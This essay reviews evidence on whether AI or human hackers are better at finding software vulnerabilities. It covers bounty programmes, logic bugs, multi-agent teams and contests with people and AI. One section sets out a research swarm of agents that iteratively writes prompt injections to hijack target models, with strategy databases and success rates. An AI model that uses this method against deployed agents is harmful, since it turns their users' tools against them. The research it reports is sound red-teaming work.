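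Bounty programmes have had to change their rules. By March 2026, Google had already received more reports about Chrome that year than in the whole of 2025, so it refocused its programme on flaws that its own systems don't already find. The bounty platform HackerOne now gives priority to hunters with a record of valid, new findings, its chief executive writes in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026). Reports from everyone else wait longer as a result. This may delay newcomers with unusual ideas, the kind of people who make a large crowd useful.

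### Flaws that set off no alarm

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. They chose these partly because a standard tool detects them automatically and almost never gives a false alarm. The model can therefore test its guesses thousands of times without human help. All 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic reported to Mozilla after an earlier, similar search were real.

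Other flaws produce no crash or other warning, because the program runs exactly as written. For example, Ana and Ben's online shop might refund loyalty points that a customer has already turned into a gift card. To spot this flaw, somebody has to know that Ana and Ben didn't mean to give gift cards away. Security specialists call this a business logic flaw.

Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, argues in an interview that people remain better than AI at finding certain kinds of software flaw (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). Her examples are a refund process that someone can abuse, an approval that someone can bypass, and several harmless-looking behaviours that together let an attacker take over an account. In a HackerOne survey, 72 percent of security researchers named business logic as their fastest-growing category of finding.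 Sprague declines to predict how long the human advantage will last.

HackerOne sells access to human hackers, so Sprague has an interest in the answer. Her evidence also doesn't separate what people find on their own from what they find with AI. Researchers earned more than $47 million on the platform in the first half of 2026, over 25 percent more than a year earlier, and she argues that payouts would be falling if AI were replacing people. But 85 percent of those surveyed said they were building their AI skills, and the platform pays for valid findings that people make with AI. One would expect payouts to rise if hunters were using AI to find more flaws, whether or not they could still find anything that the AI alone would miss.

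The argument is still plausible because it gives a reason for the difference. An optimizer needs a way to detect when an attempt has worked. A tool that is easy to run can do this for a memory error, but judging an attempt against the shop requires understanding what the owner wanted, which the owner may never have written down.

But AI already finds many flaws that no crash would reveal. Of the vulnerabilities on Anthropic's dashboard whose details are public, a dozen involve programs that fail to check properly who someone is, what they may do, or whether a certificate or message is genuine. One let anyone become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in. Another let an attacker forge certificates that the encryption library wolfSSL would accept, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's website. These flaws break rules that are much the same in all software, so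 a model can detect violations without information about the owner's business. Violations of the shop's rule about gift cards are harder to detect because the rule is specific to that shop.

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which it defines as cases where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. The simplest method worked best, which counts against the idea that finding logic bugs requires elaborate methods or is beyond language models. No people competed in the tests, so the results don't show whether people or AI are better at finding these bugs.

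Sprague's other argument is that everyone who uses the same few models inherits the same blind spots, so running one model a hundred times produces similar results. The duplicate reports about Linux support this. Radare2 is partial evidence against it. Its maintainer had used OpenAI's security service earlier in the year and fixed everything it found, yet Mythos then found 372 more. Evidently, either the two systems had different blind spots or the second was much better. In either case, an owner might get some of the variety of a human crowd by using models from different companies.

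Google's new bounty rules could provide better evidence about what people add. If Google's own AI searches Chrome first and outsiders are paid only for flaws it missed, counting the payments would show how many such flaws outsiders found. To learn how many of these were found without AI, Google would also have to ask the people it paid which tools they used.

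## Groups of AI agents, and people working with AI

Many bounty hunters now use AI to search for exploits, and some of the strongest automated attackers are now teams of agents that share notes. Comparing people to AI therefore often means comparing two groups, and the AI group may have some of the weaknesses that psychologists have found in human groups.

### Google DeepMind's swarm

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an attacker made of 16 agents, all running the same model. It looks for prompt injections like this:

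1. The program forms eight teams of two and gives each team a written strategy from a database of strategies that worked before. Agents may depart from it.
2. Each agent writes an attack, tries it on the target model, and sees a score and the target's response. It has 20 tries, so the swarm has 320.
3. Agents can post notes on their team's whiteboard. Teammates can read these in full, and other teams can read a summary.
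4. Agents can also look at leaderboards of the best attacks by their own team and by the whole swarm.
5. The search stops as soon as one agent succeeds, or when the tries run out.

In each of 100 scenarios, the target does an ordinary job, such as booking a tutoring session, and the swarm tries to make it do something unrelated, such as recording somebody's blood pressure. An attack earns partial credit if the target picks the right tool but gets some details wrong, so the agents can tell when they are getting closer.

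The table shows the share of scenarios that the swarm broke within 150 tries:

| Model running the swarm | Against Gemini 3.6 Flash | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97% | 66% | 13% |

The three Flash models were about equally good attackers, and Argon was far better. With all 320 tries, Argon broke 34 percent of the scenarios against a copy of itself and at least 90 percent against each of the six other targets.

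These figures aren't comparable with the success rate of under 1 percent that Kurakin and colleagues report for human attacks from Gray Swan's arena on recent Gemini models. Those attacks were old, while the swarm wrote new ones for each target. The swarm's goals were also harmless, so training a model to recognise harmful requests gave less protection, and the researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini.

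Nobody knows whether working as a team helped the agents, because the researchers didn't run the swarm without its whiteboards or leaderboards, or give all 320 tries to one agent. They noticed that Argon consulted the leaderboard more often than weaker attackers and converged on promising strategies sooner. But Argon was also better at wording its attacks, which may matter more.

They tested one kind of sharing, the database of strategies. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, Argon broke 65 percent of the scenarios when the database started empty and stayed empty. It broke 95 percent when the program added strategies from new kinds of success for later searches to use. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, which was weaker, the figure rose from 9 to 39 percent. GPT-Red keeps what it learns by changing the attacking model itself, whereas the swarm can keep it in a written list. The gain may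 be smaller on real products, because these scenarios all had the same structure and a trick that worked on one probably worked on many others. Still, contestants in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge had to keep their attacks private, so they had no such list to learn from.

### Organisations and independent agents

Avalon-M1, the model whose training environments needed so many repairs, provides a better test of teamwork. Zarov and colleagues trained it to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, which share files, a message board and an archive. The researchers compared this organisation with three alternatives: one agent working normally, one agent that had to keep working until it had written as much text as the organisation, and eight agents that never communicated, with another copy of the model choosing one of their answers.

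| Task | One agent | One agent, same amount of text | Eight independent agents | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| Advanced mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| Searching for obscure facts | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Work at a command line (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |

Most of the organisation's gain over the single agent came from doing more work rather than from teamwork. On the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, the agent that wrote as much text as the organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the organisation was less than a point ahead of the eight independent agents.

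The organisation's main advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent with the same amount of text, and a little over half as long as the independent agents. But the independent agents had to wait for the slowest of the eight to finish and then for the copy that chose an answer. In a search for exploits, a quick test can replace that choice and the search can stop at the first success, which might remove much of the organisation's advantage over the independent agents.

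The eight independent agents are a nominal group, and their results resemble those of people. They did best on tasks where one of eight attempts often succeeds and the right answer is easy to recognise, such as searching for obscure facts. The organisation did best on tasks that required dividing the work or combining the parts. Looking for many unrelated flaws seems closer to the first kind of task. Organising also took time, as it does for people. On long engineering problems, organisations started more slowly than a single agent because they had to hire and plan, and those with two or four hires overtook it only after about 0.4 hours.

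Two other models, which had not trained in this organisation, each scored lower with it than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, possibly because they were unfamiliar with the tools.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, tested five arrangements of agents on 20 small programs they had built, each with one vulnerability. They ran each arrangement 120 times and counted a run as a success only if the agents demonstrated the vulnerability.

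| Arrangement | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three independent agents, best result counts | 64.2% |
| Two branches, each testing one suspicion | 51.7% |
| One agent | 50.8% |
| Three agents that vote on what to test | 45.8% |
| A planner that directs a specialist | 36.7% |

Voting is a poor way to look for exploits because one agent with the right idea can find an exploit, but the other two can outvote it. The arrangements also differed in how many suspicions they tested. The single agent tested every suspicion on its list, the voters tested at most two, and the planner's specialist tested one. The lower scores may be due more to this difference than to communication itself.

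The three independent agents also gained less than the formula for separate searchers suggests. If each had an independent 50.8 percent chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed in 88 percent of runs. Some programs were much harder than others, and the three agents used the same model and instructions, so they often failed together. They cost about two and a half times as much per flaw as one agent.

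Using models from different companies helps somewhat. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The best model found 207 of the flaws (78.1 percent), and all eight together found 242. The four best models each found about three quarters. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed the same flaw only about once, yet all eight missed 23. This supports what HackerOne's chief executive argues, that AI searchers share blind spots, but it doesn't show that people would have found the flaws the models missed. Developers had accepted all 265 changes at the time.

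### Hidden profiles in groups of models

Agents can fail to combine clues for the same reason as Ana and Ben. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 problems modelled on the hidden-profile experiments with people. Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1 percent of the time after discussing a problem whose facts were divided among them, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent with all the facts.

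On three of the problems, Li and colleagues also tested people:

| | Facts divided, before discussion | Facts divided, after discussion | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and about a third for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, closed about 59 percent of its gap on the full set of problems, so it may have pooled facts as well as people did. All these models are now old, and models that reasoned better alone didn't reliably pool facts better in groups.

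Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The larger groups worked on different problems, which may explain some of the decline, but the pattern fits research on people. As human groups grow, they spend more of their discussion on facts that everyone knows and less on facts that only one member knows.

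Requiring every agent to begin by disclosing everything it knew largely fixed the failure, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 problems from 3.7 to 92.6 percent. The agents could use the facts well once they had them. A less demanding rule, under which each agent had to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason the current favourite might be wrong before anyone voted, raised accuracy on the same problems to 80 percent. In a separate test on three problems, merely asking agents to share everything worked much less well than requiring it.

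Agents therefore lose information that only one member has, much as people do, and GPT-4.1 lost more of it. But a program can force agents to share that information in almost no time. Four human testers might need an hour to read out every oddity they noticed, while agents can copy them all to a shared file in seconds. One of the agents still has to see which two oddities combine into an exploit.

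Later experiments suggest that groups of models also handle disagreement badly. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats about the Wason card puzzle with discussions among small open models. The models followed the majority more, settled earlier, and more often failed to mention a card that only one member had picked. But groups of one model ended up better than their best member had been in 50 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for human groups and 10 percent for groups of another model.

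Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams of four models scored 6.3 to 41.1 percent below their best member on standard AI tests, even when they knew which member was the expert. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. Compromising also protected the teams from a member who was trying to sabotage the work. In a search for exploits, a compromise between a working attack and other proposals is useless, but the team could settle the disagreement by testing the attack.

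A physics project shows how well agents can combine partial findings under better conditions. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents looked for mathematical descriptions of a material in which a fragile quantum state would be more robust. Success was measured by an energy gap, which a computer could calculate. Swarms that shared a message board widened the gap up to 10.8-fold from one starting point and 16.3-fold from another. The best of six isolated agents widened it 3.2-fold and 11.5-fold from the same starting points.

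According to the logs from the first starting point, the difference arose because large gains required two kinds of adjustment at once, and different agents had found the useful adjustments of each kind. In a swarm of 18 agents, one combined the findings of six, and further improvements brought the gain to 10.6-fold. Agents in the swarm made both kinds of adjustment together in 45 percent of their requests, compared with less than 1 percent for isolated agents. The swarm had three times as many agents as the isolated group, but its size alone seems unlikely to account for this difference.

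These agents were newer models than those in HiddenBench, and they had a written board and a calculation that confirmed every small improvement. Agents searching for exploits may have the board but not the calculation. Ana's cancellation rule would earn no score by itself, so an agent might notice it and not post it.

### People who search with AI

In teams of people and AI, the AI is not always the weaker member. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest. Participants could use a chat assistant with several Claude models. The contest had 17 new challenges, and teams proved they had solved one by recovering a hidden piece of text called a flag.

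Before the contest, most participants said they expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and sent back the output within 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected a command. Participants with a lot of experience using AI succeeded at 62 percent of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27 percent for those with little.

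The researchers also ran AI agents without human help on the same challenges, using the same models. The best one earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second. It cost less than $100 and ran for about four hours. It was the best of 12 combinations of agent software and model, so its rank overstates how well agents do in general. The agents could also run commands themselves, while participants had to copy text back and forth. Even so, adding people to the AI seems to have made the result worse for most teams in this contest.

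People in the best human teams helped the assistant by telling it what they suspected and what they had observed, for example that a server seemed to delay its replies on purpose. People also solved a larger share of the reverse-engineering challenges, which involve working out what a program does without its source code.

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports on a larger contest in November 2025, in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 teams without them attempted 36 challenges. On an average challenge, the share of teams that succeeded was 3.2 times as high with AI as without. Among the top 5 percent of teams, the ratio was 1.69. The best team without AI solved all 36 challenges, and the best team with AI solved 32. If a challenge counts as solved when any team in the group solves it, the teams without AI beat the AI-assisted teams by 36 to 33.

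There were eight times as many teams without AI, so one of them was more likely to be exceptional. The teams also chose their own method, as in the Crucible data, and skilled and determined people may be quicker to set up an agent. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* reports that 68 percent of the company's top 25 teams had an AI agent, although agents made up only 2.7 percent of accounts. Agents submitted only 4.2 percent of the flags, so human members may account for much of the top teams' success. The 3.2-fold ratio could therefore greatly overstate what AI adds to a given team.

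The fairest comparison is still the study by Yu and colleagues. It suggests a real but smaller benefit, since the group with an AI agent found about two thirds more distinct flaws than the group without one.

### What the people contribute

A beginner working with AI can now find a real software flaw. Greg Otto, a reporter at the news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find, test and report a vulnerability in six hours (Otto 2026, *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on for editing files that more than 40,000 WordPress sites use. CyberScoop calls the flaw critical, and an outside security company confirmed it within a day.

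The flaw was of a well-known type that allows cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker's web page makes a logged-in administrator's browser send commands to the administrator's own site. Otto didn't know most of the technical terms and, by his own account, followed them like directions on a map. He decided to look for software that was neither abandoned nor as heavily studied as Linux, and the AI helped choose the target by suggesting file-management add-ons. One published success doesn't show how often beginners succeed, since a reporter who found nothing would have had less to write about.

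Much of the evidence suggests that skilled people add what Otto couldn't by choosing goals, supplying context and checking results. The physicists picked the problem and told the agents what would count as progress, then left most of the search to them. MSSP Alert reports that Hack The Box says its strongest teams had experienced people who directed the AI, checked its results and made the final decisions. Hack The Box has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells training to such people, but experts in the university contest did better by telling the assistant what they knew, which supports part of it.

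There is much less evidence that people add new classes of exploit. The expert in the Linux kernel case and the two people who got in through the gateway in Yu and colleagues' study found routes that the AI had missed, but neither route was necessarily a new kind of attack. DeepMind's swarm adds a strategy to its database whenever a success fits none of the existing ones, but Kurakin and colleagues don't report whether any of the added strategies were new to human experts.

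On this evidence, people who work with AI help mainly by directing its search and judging which results to believe, and only occasionally supply the decisive idea. Contest scores can't show how often they supply it, because a flag is the same whether a person or the AI had the idea. A better test would run the same AI alone many times on the same target as a mixed team, then have experts examine the team's exploits that the AI never finds alone.
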